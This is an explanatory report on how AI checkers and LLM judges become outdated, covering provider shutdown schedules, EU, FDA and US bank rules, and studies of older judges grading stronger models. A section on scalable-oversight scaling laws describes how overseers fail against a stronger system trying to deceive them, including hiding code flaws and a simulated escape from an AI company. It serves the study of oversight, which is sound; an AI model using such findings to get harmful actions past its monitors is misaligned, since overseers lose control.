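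Credit scores are easier to check than LLM judges because borrowers eventually repay or default, whatever any model predicted. Analysts can use those outcomes to compare an old score with a new one on the loans that were made. The insurer has no such outcome to show whether a letter was accurate and clear.

Borrowers also change more slowly than AI systems. Classic FICO still ranks them almost as well as VantageScore 4.0 after more than 20 years, but that doesn't show that a 2024 language model would do as well on the output of models built two decades later. Borrowers learn to raise their scores, for instance by paying down their cards, but far less thoroughly than a model in training learns to raise its score from a reward model.

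Finally, the mortgage industry was able to take years to switch because FICO kept supplying the old score. The insurer's provider may shut down the 2024 model long before a transition that long is finished.

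## Who decides when an AI checker is retired

The provider of a rented language model can set a shutdown date, and a checker built on that model stops working that day even if the organisation using it has not finished testing a replacement. An organisation that holds its own copy of a model faces no such date. Regulators seldom set a retirement date, but their rules can make changing a model cheaper or more expensive than keeping it.

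### Notice periods for rented models

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for programming, and previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI emails customers who are using the model, and it may shut a model down sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

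OpenAI has not always given six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. These are general models, so six months' notice would have put the shutdown in mid-April. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice. An organisation whose checker runs on one of these models had 92 days, including Christmas and New Year, to choose a successor, find a new threshold and warn everyone who uses the scores.

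The policy can also change. OpenAI gave several image generators six months' notice in June 2026, and in August its *Deprecations* did not list image generators in the three-month group. By November it did. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 and o3, from GPT-5.6 Sol in August to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. A customer who had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would be starting with a model that OpenAI had already superseded.

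OpenAI puts a date in the names of many versions, so anyone can work out roughly how long a pinned version lasts:

| Pinned version | Shutdown date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | October 23, 2026 | 21 months |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
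| GPT-5, August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months |

Newer versions seem to be retired sooner, but the table exaggerates the trend. It includes a model from late 2025 only if OpenAI has already set a retirement date, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had none in November. Even so, an organisation that installs a new OpenAI model as a checker should probably expect to replace it within one and a half to three years.

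OpenAI says it retires old models to improve reliability and to make it easier for developers to choose the right one. Neither reason concerns how well a model does a particular checking job, such as reviewing insurance letters, so the retirement date may be too early for one customer and far too late for another.

A deadline can still do some good. In the earlier example, the insurer kept its old model because its own savings would not cover the $300,000 cost of switching, although its customers stood to gain much more than it did. A shutdown date forces the insurer to switch. It has to pay most of the $300,000 whichever model it moves to, so it may as well choose the best one, and its customers benefit. But if every model lasts two years, the insurer pays that cost every two years, even when the successor is no better.

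Customers gain little by staying on the same model, because they only delay the cost of switching until the provider shuts the model down.

### Fine-tuned judges and the tools around them

Fine-tuned versions of a model stop working on the same day as the model they came from. A company may have spent months collecting examples of good verdicts and training GPT-4o mini on them, but its judge will still stop working on January 14. The company keeps the examples and could train another model on them, but OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages since May 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers cannot start new training jobs there. Digital Matters concludes that these customers have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on.

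Developers had already complained about this in the spring. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the shutdowns announced in April, one developer urged the company to keep the fine-tuned models that "many of us spent disproportionate amounts of time tweaking to our needs".

A checker also needs instructions and software to run it, and OpenAI has been retiring some of those too. It scheduled its Evals platform, including the graders customers had built there, to shut down on November 30, 2026. Reusable prompts, which let customers store a model's instructions on OpenAI's servers, were due to end the same day. A customer with a GPT-4o judge, a stored prompt and an Evals grader therefore faced three deadlines in less than seven weeks. Moving the prompt and the grader elsewhere with their content unchanged is ordinary software work, but customers can't move the judge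 that way.

OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for their use. It publishes no price and asks customers to contact its sales team, so the shutdown date is negotiable for these developers.

OpenAI can also keep its own checkers for longer than its customers can keep theirs. A customer who built a filter on GPT-4o has to replace it in January, but OpenAI can choose when to retire its free moderation filter, which is also built on GPT-4o. That filter was not on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns in mid-November. OpenAI closed the filter's predecessor, text-moderation, in October 2025 after six months' notice.

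Notice periods do not protect a customer who uses an alias. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and the company moved it to a new version on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. A checker set to that name would have changed three times without any shutdown. For products that customers rely on, OpenAI recommends its main models instead.

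Even those names are less fixed than they used to be. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Luna, which it lists under a name without a date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had weakened the model's understanding of images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A checker that screens pictures could have started giving different verdicts after the fix, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

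### The same model from another company

A company that sells access to another company's model can decide when its customers lose it. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and sets its own retirement dates. A customer asked about these dates on Microsoft's help forum in Patel (2026), *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*. According to the answer he accepted, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would stop on March 31, 2026 for customers with a standard deployment and on October 1 for those with reserved or global capacity. OpenAI's own customers can use the same version until January 14, 2027. An organisation that uses this version as a checker could therefore lose it more than nine months earlier with a standard Azure deployment than if it had bought access from OpenAI.

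Azure also lets customers choose whether to stay on a version until it expires, after which every request returns an error, or have Azure upgrade them automatically. For a checker, the automatic upgrade can be worse. If the insurer's requests fail, the letters pile up and somebody notices within hours, provided the system holds letters it cannot check. After an automatic upgrade, the letters keep moving, and a model that nobody at the insurer has tested applies the old threshold of 80.

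Google Cloud says its terms of service set the minimum time that the services they list must remain available after being deprecated. A contractual promise like this is harder to shorten than a policy on a help page. Google gave users of Vertex Explainable AI, a tool that helps to explain a model's predictions, a year's notice from March 2026. But this tool is a software feature, so the example does not show that customers get a year's notice for a model.

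### The grader of Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam to measure how much leading models know. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. A judge model picks the final answer out of each response and compares it with the known answer. Scale Labs' ranking page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, names the judge as o3-mini-2025-01-31, a small OpenAI model, and warns that another judge could differ slightly on edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be.

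On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down this exact version of o3-mini on October 23. By August it was suggesting GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), an article in a Brazilian technology magazine, reports that the October shutdown went ahead. It gives versions of GPT-4 and o1 as examples but does not name o3-mini. By mid-November, though, OpenAI no longer listed o3-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, so it was almost certainly shut down with the others.

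A month after the shutdown, Scale Labs still named o3-mini as the judge. It had not announced a successor or any regrading of old results on the benchmark's page. The ranking included a new entry, Sonnet 5.5, which scored 46.12 per cent. o3-mini could have graded that model if Scale Labs ran the grading before October 23. After that date, Scale Labs must have either arranged continued access to o3-mini or used a different judge, and outsiders cannot tell which. Ten changed verdicts would be enough to reverse the order of the models in second and fourth place, although Scale Labs treats differences that small as ties.

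Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to regrading. The ranking has 55 entries with 2,500 questions each, or 137,500 responses. If the judge read 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and wrote 200 for each response, regrading everything would cost about $27.50 at GPT-6 Luna's standard price of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Even with ten times as many tokens per verdict, it would cost less than $300. Scale Labs would need to have kept the responses, but it would not need new human marks, because the experts who wrote the questions also supplied the answers.

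The benchmark's owners have planned for changing its questions. On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected copy of the exam that researchers can switch to when the original no longer distinguishes between the best models. The announcement does not cover replacing the judge.

Other evaluators have meanwhile chosen their own judges. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same exam, using the official judge instructions with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The company warns that the scores are not directly comparable with those from its earlier version of the exam, mainly because the questions differ. Unless the benchmark's owners name a successor, each evaluator can pick a different judge and publish results under similar names.

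The same thing may soon happen to HealthBench, a test in which models reply to 5,000 conversations about health. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-4.1 as the test's grader, and OpenAI will shut that model down on January 14. For another test, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and assigns each check to the same judge every time so that results stay comparable. The panel reduces bias towards any one company's models, but it also makes the test depend on three shutdown schedules. When the first of the three models is shut down, the checks assigned to it will lose their judge.

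### The end of Google's Perspective

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, is retiring Perspective, a free service that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Unlike OpenAI when it retires a model, Jigsaw has not named a replacement. Publishers use Perspective to moderate readers' comments, and for years it was also the standard measure of toxicity in AI research. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or larger quotas until February, so existing users had at least ten months' warning. It offers no direct help with migration, noting only that other tools have drawn on Perspective's capabilities.

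Jigsaw says it is retiring Perspective because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and its own mission is changing. These reasons are sensible for Jigsaw, but they don't cover the needs of research that depends on the scores. Researchers have used Perspective to label training data, filter language models' training text and grade the finished models. A mistake in Perspective could therefore affect all three stages, and the final grade would not reveal it because Perspective would make the same mistake when grading.

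While Perspective was still available, Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model behind it without telling users, which changed research results. Researchers comparing language models over several years may partly have been comparing versions of Perspective without knowing it.

Researchers have preserved part of the old standard by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Anyone building a new toxicity scorer can run it on the same texts and see where the two disagree. But the published scores don't cover new text. A laboratory that wants to know in 2027 whether its latest model is less toxic than one from 2022 will need to score both models' output with a different tool, which it can do only if somebody kept what the 2022 model wrote.

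### Models that an organisation holds itself

An organisation can avoid these dates by running a model whose weights it holds. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they make up the model together with a fairly small amount of software. Several companies publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. One developer in the thread *Deprecation notice* wrote that, because of OpenAI's shutdowns, he would turn to Mistral, a French company that publishes weights, or to Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

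Storing a model's weights is cheap. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model costs more, because it needs specialised chips and staff to maintain them. To keep the model's verdicts the same, the organisation also has to preserve its exact instructions, its settings and the software that runs it. Different software or chips can round numbers differently, which may change a close verdict. Security updates will eventually force some of these changes, but the organisation can choose when to make them and test the result first.

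An organisation that holds a checker's weights, rather than renting the model, can also keep using it after taking it out of service. If the insurer held the weights of its 2024 model, it could switch to a newer one tomorrow and keep scoring a few hundred letters a month with the old one, so that the board could still follow the trend. Researchers could have done the same with Perspective if they had held its weights.

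The drawback of ownership is that nobody else will ever make the organisation reconsider. Leaving the model running is the cheapest option each month, so the insurer would never have a financial reason to stop. The US agencies with computer systems more than fifty years old were in this position. Ownership therefore rewards leaving a model unchanged more than the other arrangements compared here. An owner that wants the benefits of a deadline has to set one itself, for example by requiring managers to justify the checker again every year.

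The insurer cannot take this route with its present model because the provider has never released the weights. Switching to a model it could own would require retesting and a new threshold, like any other replacement, but after that no provider could force the insurer to replace its model.

### Europe's exemption for unchanged systems

Regulators can favour an old model without naming it. Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act exempts many systems that were on the market or in use before a cut-off date from the Act's rules for high-risk AI, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Those rules cover uses such as marking exams, screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, and their requirements include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy.

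The EU's 2024 Act originally set the cut-off at August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone both the high-risk rules and the cut-off. The new cut-off is December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including the three above, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them. The Act's bans, such as those on certain kinds of manipulation, apply to both old and new systems.

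Suppose two companies sell exam-marking software to private schools. One launches its product in November 2027 and the other launches a better one in January 2028. The second company must comply with the high-risk rules from launch, while the first is exempt as long as it doesn't significantly change its product's design. If the first company discovers in 2029 that its model marks some pupils unfairly and rebuilds it, the rebuilt product loses the exemption. Article 111 therefore gives companies a reason to leave a model unchanged. That incentive may be strongest for the systems that most need improvement, since they would cost the most to bring up to standard.

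Lawmakers granted the exemption because thousands of organisations would otherwise have had to document systems built before anyone knew what the rules would require, and some would have had to withdraw systems that worked well. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply. The 2030 deadline prevents public bodies from using the exemption indefinitely. That deadline would apply to an engine like the one that marks school exams in Texas if a European education ministry used it.

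The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which elsewhere in the Act means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing an AI judge's model would probably qualify, because a new model can change the accuracy of every verdict, though the text is not conclusive. Correcting a spelling mistake in the judge's instructions would hardly qualify.

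If so, the exemption is worth much less to organisations that rent their models. Suppose a private language school marks its tests with GPT-4.1. It has to replace the model in January 2027, before the December 2027 cut-off, so it keeps the exemption. If the next model lasts two years, the school has to replace it early in 2029, and the high-risk rules then apply. A rival that holds its own weights could stay exempt indefinitely. Both have a reason to upgrade shortly before the cut-off and then change as little as possible.

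### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software. Manufacturers normally have to submit an approved device for another review if they want to make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This protects patients but discourages manufacturers from improving a model, since every retraining could require another application. Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve plans for some future changes together with the device. The agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

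In what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly.

A hypothetical program reads brain scans and moves those with suspected bleeds to the front of a radiologist's queue. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new kinds of scanner and wants to retrain the program on their images. The maker's plan for this update might require a test on 1,000 scans not used in training, and allow a release only if the new version finds at least 92 per cent of the bleeds and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The maker can then release a retrained version that finds 94 per cent and passes the false-alarm test, but if the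 retrained version finds only 91 per cent, the old one stays in use. Because the maker set the pass mark before it knew the results, it cannot lower the mark to suit a disappointing model.

These plans reduce the incentive to leave a model unchanged, but only for improvements that the manufacturer foresaw. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA expects the planned changes to be specific. A manufacturer that wanted to replace its program with one built on a new kind of model would probably need a new review. The plans also don't require updates, so a manufacturer could get approval for yearly retraining and never do it.

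Under the EU AI Act, future changes that a provider sets out when its high-risk system is first assessed do not count as substantial modifications. But a system exempt under Article 111 has never gone through that assessment, so its owner has no approved list of changes to rely on.

### Validation at US banks

Bank supervisors in the United States have long expected banks to keep testing the models they use, even those they have not changed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Under the guidance, people who did not build a model should examine whether its design makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Monitoring includes benchmarking, or comparing the model's results with those of an alternative. The agencies expected banks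 to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change.

This gives a bank some reason to leave a model unchanged, since a replacement needs a full validation before use and the existing model needs only a review. But the existing model's advantage is much smaller than under Article 111. An old model that no longer predicts well should fail its review, and benchmarking may show the bank that a better one exists. The insurer has done no such review or benchmarking since it stopped collecting human marks in 2024. Supervisors can also remove the bank's choice, as the rule naming Classic FICO did for mortgages.

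SR 11-7 also covered models bought from outside suppliers. Under its guidance, banks should validate these models like their own, keep as much knowledge of them in-house as possible, and have a plan in case the supplier withdrew the model. A bank that followed this advice with a rented language model would have been much better prepared for the notice of October 14.

In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that leaves more to each bank's judgement of the risk. It still covers credit-scoring and other conventional models, but it excludes generative AI on the grounds that the technology is new and changing quickly. A bank that uses an LLM judge to check customer letters must therefore decide for itself, under its general duty to manage risk, how often to test the judge and what to do when the provider retires it.

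## How well older checkers judge stronger systems

An organisation that can choose when to replace its checker needs to know how quickly the old one loses accuracy. In the worst case in its table, the insurer assumed that the 2024 model misses half of the newer drafting system's errors. In the most direct experiment, accuracy fell by a few percentage points when judges moved from one group of models to a stronger one. Judges do far worse on questions they cannot answer themselves, but giving them a correct answer to compare against restores most of the lost accuracy.

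### Old judges and new answers

Singh and colleagues started with 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and had nine language models attempt each one 20 times. The models fell into two groups. Four older or smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were right in 17 to 26 per cent of attempts. Five newer or larger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were right in 42 to 50 per cent.

The researchers then built pairs of answers to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

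The researchers trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a judge to imitate good written verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it a good and a bad verdict on the same pair and makes the good one more likely. The third method combines the two. For every judge and method, they trained one version on the older group's answers and another on the newer group's.

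Let A(old, new) be the accuracy of a judge trained on old answers and tested on new ones. The two main measures are then:

FutureProof = A(old, new) − A(old, old)

RefreshAdvantage = A(new, new) − A(old, new)

A negative FutureProof means that the old judge does worse on newer answers. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining. These are the results for one of the smaller judges, Ministral 8B, with the combined method:

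| Ministral 8B | Accuracy on older answers | Accuracy on newer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.81% | 29.14% |
| Trained on older answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Trained on newer answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |

On the mathematics problems, judges trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones, and retraining raised their scores by 0.3 to 7.6 points. This held for all nine combinations of judge and method. In one case, the score fell by 3.46 points on newer answers (the FutureProof measure) and rose by 7.60 points with retraining (RefreshAdvantage), the largest gain in the study.

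On the older group's answers, the retrained judges scored at most 3.3 points below judges trained on those answers, and three of the nine scored higher. So an organisation that still receives some work from older systems would lose little by switching to a retrained judge.

Newer answers may be harder to judge, so the negative FutureProof figures do not prove that training on old answers made the judges outdated. Untrained versions of the three models also scored lower on newer answers, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. But eight of the nine retrained judges did better on newer answers than on older ones, so training can overcome the difficulty. RefreshAdvantage is the better measure of how much replacing a judge helps, because it compares two judges on the same answers.

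The results also depend on the subject. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 fields from law to physics. The losses there were only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Unfamiliar questions reduced the judges' performance slightly more than newer answers did. Judges trained on the older group's answers scored an average of 4.6 points lower on mathematics problems they hadn't seen in training than on those they had. A new type of insurance policy might therefore reduce the accuracy of the insurer's checker as much as a new drafting system would.

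The study covers only one step between an older and a newer group of models, and the newer group still failed at least half of its attempts at the mathematics problems. The gap between the leading models of 2024 and those of 2026 is much larger. The losses could add up over several generations, but the experiment did not test that. The judges were also small models trained for the job, whereas the insurer uses a general model with written instructions.

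### Why better writers make harder mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers an explanation for the lower scores on newer answers. It reports that most judges recognised correct answers fairly reliably, but their success at spotting wrong answers depended on which model had written them. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The pattern held in three subject areas and for nearly all the judges.

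An old drafting system at the insurer might give March as the date of a burst pipe in one paragraph and May in the next. A newer one might misread the date in the claim file and then apply the policy correctly to the wrong date. The 2024 model could catch the contradiction from the letter alone, but it would have to check the file to catch the misreading. This suggests that as its drafting systems improve, the insurer should expect more false acceptances rather than more false rejections of good letters. Its handlers would not see the change because they read only the blocked letters.

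### JudgeBench from 2025 to 2026

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on errors of this harder kind in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave them 350 pairs of right and wrong answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. As in the shelf-life study, a judge had to prefer the right answer whether it came first or second.

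GPT-4o scored only 56.6 per cent on these pairs. In November 2026, Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, published results for much newer judges on the same pairs:

| Judge | Score on JudgeBench | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | Subramanian |
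| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | Subramanian |

Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because Subramanian averaged the results for the two orders instead of requiring the judge to be right in both, but the best judges have still clearly improved a great deal. Newer judges aren't always better, though. In the table, Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, scored lower than o3-mini had more than a year earlier, despite the more lenient scoring. Reasoning seems to matter more than release date. When Subramanian let a model with only 4 billion parameters reason before its verdict, its score rose from 65.6 to 84.0 per cent.

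These scores support replacing a 2024 judge, but they do not show how well the new judges handle answers from newer models. The answers came from GPT-4o, so Opus 5.5 was judging a model about two years older than itself. Singh and colleagues found that judging an older model is easier than judging a newer one.

Tan and colleagues did test their judges on a stronger writer, using another 270 pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. All five judges they tried scored lower on these than on the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers. Four lost between 0.9 and 7.1 points. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, fell from 64.3 to 44.8 per cent. The new set contained a larger share of knowledge questions, which may explain some of the loss, but it is unlikely to account for a fall of almost 20 points. A model seems to have particular trouble spotting its own mistakes. If the insurer replaced its checker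 with the same model that writes the letters, it could lose much of the benefit of a newer judge.

Judges' accuracy was also roughly in line with their ability to answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6 per cent of the JudgeBench problems when asked directly, close to its 56.6 per cent accuracy as a judge. In programming, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1 per cent of the problems but picked the right program in only 64.3 per cent of the pairs. In mathematics, GPT-4o was better at judging answers (75.0 per cent) than at solving the problems (58.9 per cent).

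### Grading with the answer in hand

If judging depends on being able to solve the problem, a judge should do much better when given the solution. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions, written by professionals, and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question, and people marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. The researchers then measured how well five of the models, acting as judges, agreed with the human marks.

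They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share o of the answers and would agree on a share e by chance, kappa is (o − e)/(1 − e). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

| Questions | No reference answer | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
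|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without an answer to compare against, GPT-4o judged responses well only when it could answer the question itself. On the questions it couldn't answer, seeing its own wrong answers made its judgments even worse, but seeing correct answers written by people brought it almost back to its usual level. The other four judges showed broadly the same pattern. With human-written answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could agree with the experts better than GPT-4o did without them.

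A reference answer's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were right, while deliberately wrong references were worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark, they found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

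A newer model can also supply the reference answer. Subramanian tested 14 "decision models", which choose between fixed options and give a probability for each without writing any text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer to each JudgeBench question, and the decision models only had to check whether a response agreed with it. All 14 improved, and Kev-4B, the weakest, rose from 66.6 to 88.0 per cent. An organisation might keep an old checker in use for longer in the same way, though its verdicts would then depend heavily on the newer model's answers.

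References help less when a good response needs more than a correct final answer. On RewardBench 2, a broader test in which the judge picks the best of four responses, the same method lowered the scores of the four strongest decision models.

These findings explain why a model as small as o3-mini could grade much stronger models on Humanity's Last Exam, where experts had supplied the answers. The insurer would struggle to supply such answers, because every claim is different and preparing a verified answer for each letter would take about as much work as writing the letter.

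### Reliable averages and unreliable verdicts

An older judge may still rank systems correctly overall after its verdicts on individual answers have become doubtful. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a test in which three small judges, including GPT-5-mini, graded three stronger models' answers to 615 questions. The judges produced the same ranking when their grades were averaged over all the questions, but all three ranked the answers identically on only 35 per cent of individual questions.

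Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so three judges guessing at random would all agree one time in 36. The judges' agreement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but they could share a bias. More closely matched models are also harder to rank correctly, as when Llama 3 70B put ten leading models of 2024 badly out of order. A company that uses an old judge to choose between two drafting systems may get a sound answer because errors in individual verdicts can average out. The insurer acts on every verdict, so averaging protects it less.

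How well a model judges also depends on the kind of verdict it gives. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap judges with leading ones on proofs written in ordinary language. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, did as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, at about a hundredth of the cost. The leading judges were better at scoring the quality of proofs, with correlations to human marks of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. An older model might therefore remain adequate for pass-or-fail decisions after it has fallen behind at scoring quality.

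Replacing a checker with a newer model from the same family may not improve its judging. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and its successor GPT-6 Luna judged customer-service work almost equally well, with overall agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.58.

### How the odds change with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a general curve for how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Each side has an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for its skill at that particular task. If the overseer's rating is G and the other system's is H, the overseer succeeds with probability:

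P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it checks has a 50 per cent chance of success. That chance falls to 24 per cent if the overseer is 200 points behind, and to 9 per cent if it is 400 points behind.

A model needs some minimum general ability to do a task, and small improvements below that minimum don't change its rating at the task. Above the minimum, its rating rises linearly with general ability until it reaches a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

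If a checker never changes, its rating at the task, G, is fixed, and only the checked system's rating, H, can change. Suppose the two start level and the checked system then gains 400 points of general ability. If each of those points adds half a point at the task, H rises by 200 and the checker's chance of success drops from 50 to 24 per cent. If H had already reached its ceiling, it would not rise and the checker's chance would stay at 50 per cent.

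Engels and colleagues fitted the curve to four games between language models and estimated the chance of successful oversight when the stronger side is 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed a chain of intermediate models to help where that improved the odds. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for judging a debate, 13.5 for the party game Mafia, 10.0 for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

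General ability here is measured by ratings based on people's votes between chatbot replies, and a 400-point lead means winning about ten votes in eleven. The games assume an opponent that tries to deceive the overseer. The insurer's drafting system makes mistakes without trying to deceive anyone, so these percentages don't predict how well a checker would judge its letters. They are more relevant to an approver like the one in Claude Code, if a coding agent ever tried to get a harmful action past it.

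### When a system trains against the judge

The accuracy figures above come from answers that no system had tuned to score well with the judge, so they may be a poor guide once a model is trained against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train models to write stories, the models trained with the quick judges wrote better stories in seven of eight comparisons.

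In one of these comparisons, the writer trained by the quick judge reached a peak rating of 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end. The ratings came from a larger judge that, like the quick judge, answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that quick judges train better writers, but it gives developers a reason to test a reward model in a training run rather than rely on its score on stored examples.

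### Judges that share a system's mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), they measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They adjusted for accuracy because good models often agree anyway. For example, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions.

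Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from a range of models to 8,707 exam questions, without reference answers. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the exam, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, including models from other companies. After allowing for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still 0.35 to 0.65.

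They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A leading judge from 2026 is more capable than the insurer's 2024 model, but it may also share more weaknesses with the system that now writes the letters. An older judge with different weaknesses could catch a few errors that the newer one misses, so it may be worth keeping as a second reader.

Recent evidence on favouritism is mixed. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports that judges marking legal research against a detailed list of requirements were not lenient towards models from their own company. The contact-centre study also concluded that such favouritism did not greatly affect its rankings. Both looked at models from the same company, whereas Goel and colleagues looked at models that make the same mistakes, whoever built them. A detailed list of requirements may also reduce favouritism by giving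 the judge less reason to rely on its own knowledge.

Judges can share mistakes even without favouritism. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confident but wrong according to the official labels. Three LLM judges assessed the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts matched Jev's. Taking the middle verdict of the three corrected only two cases. Some of the labels may have been wrong, which would also explain the agreement. But if the labels are mostly right, adding more judges of the same general kind gives much less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent.

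### Which checkers age quickly

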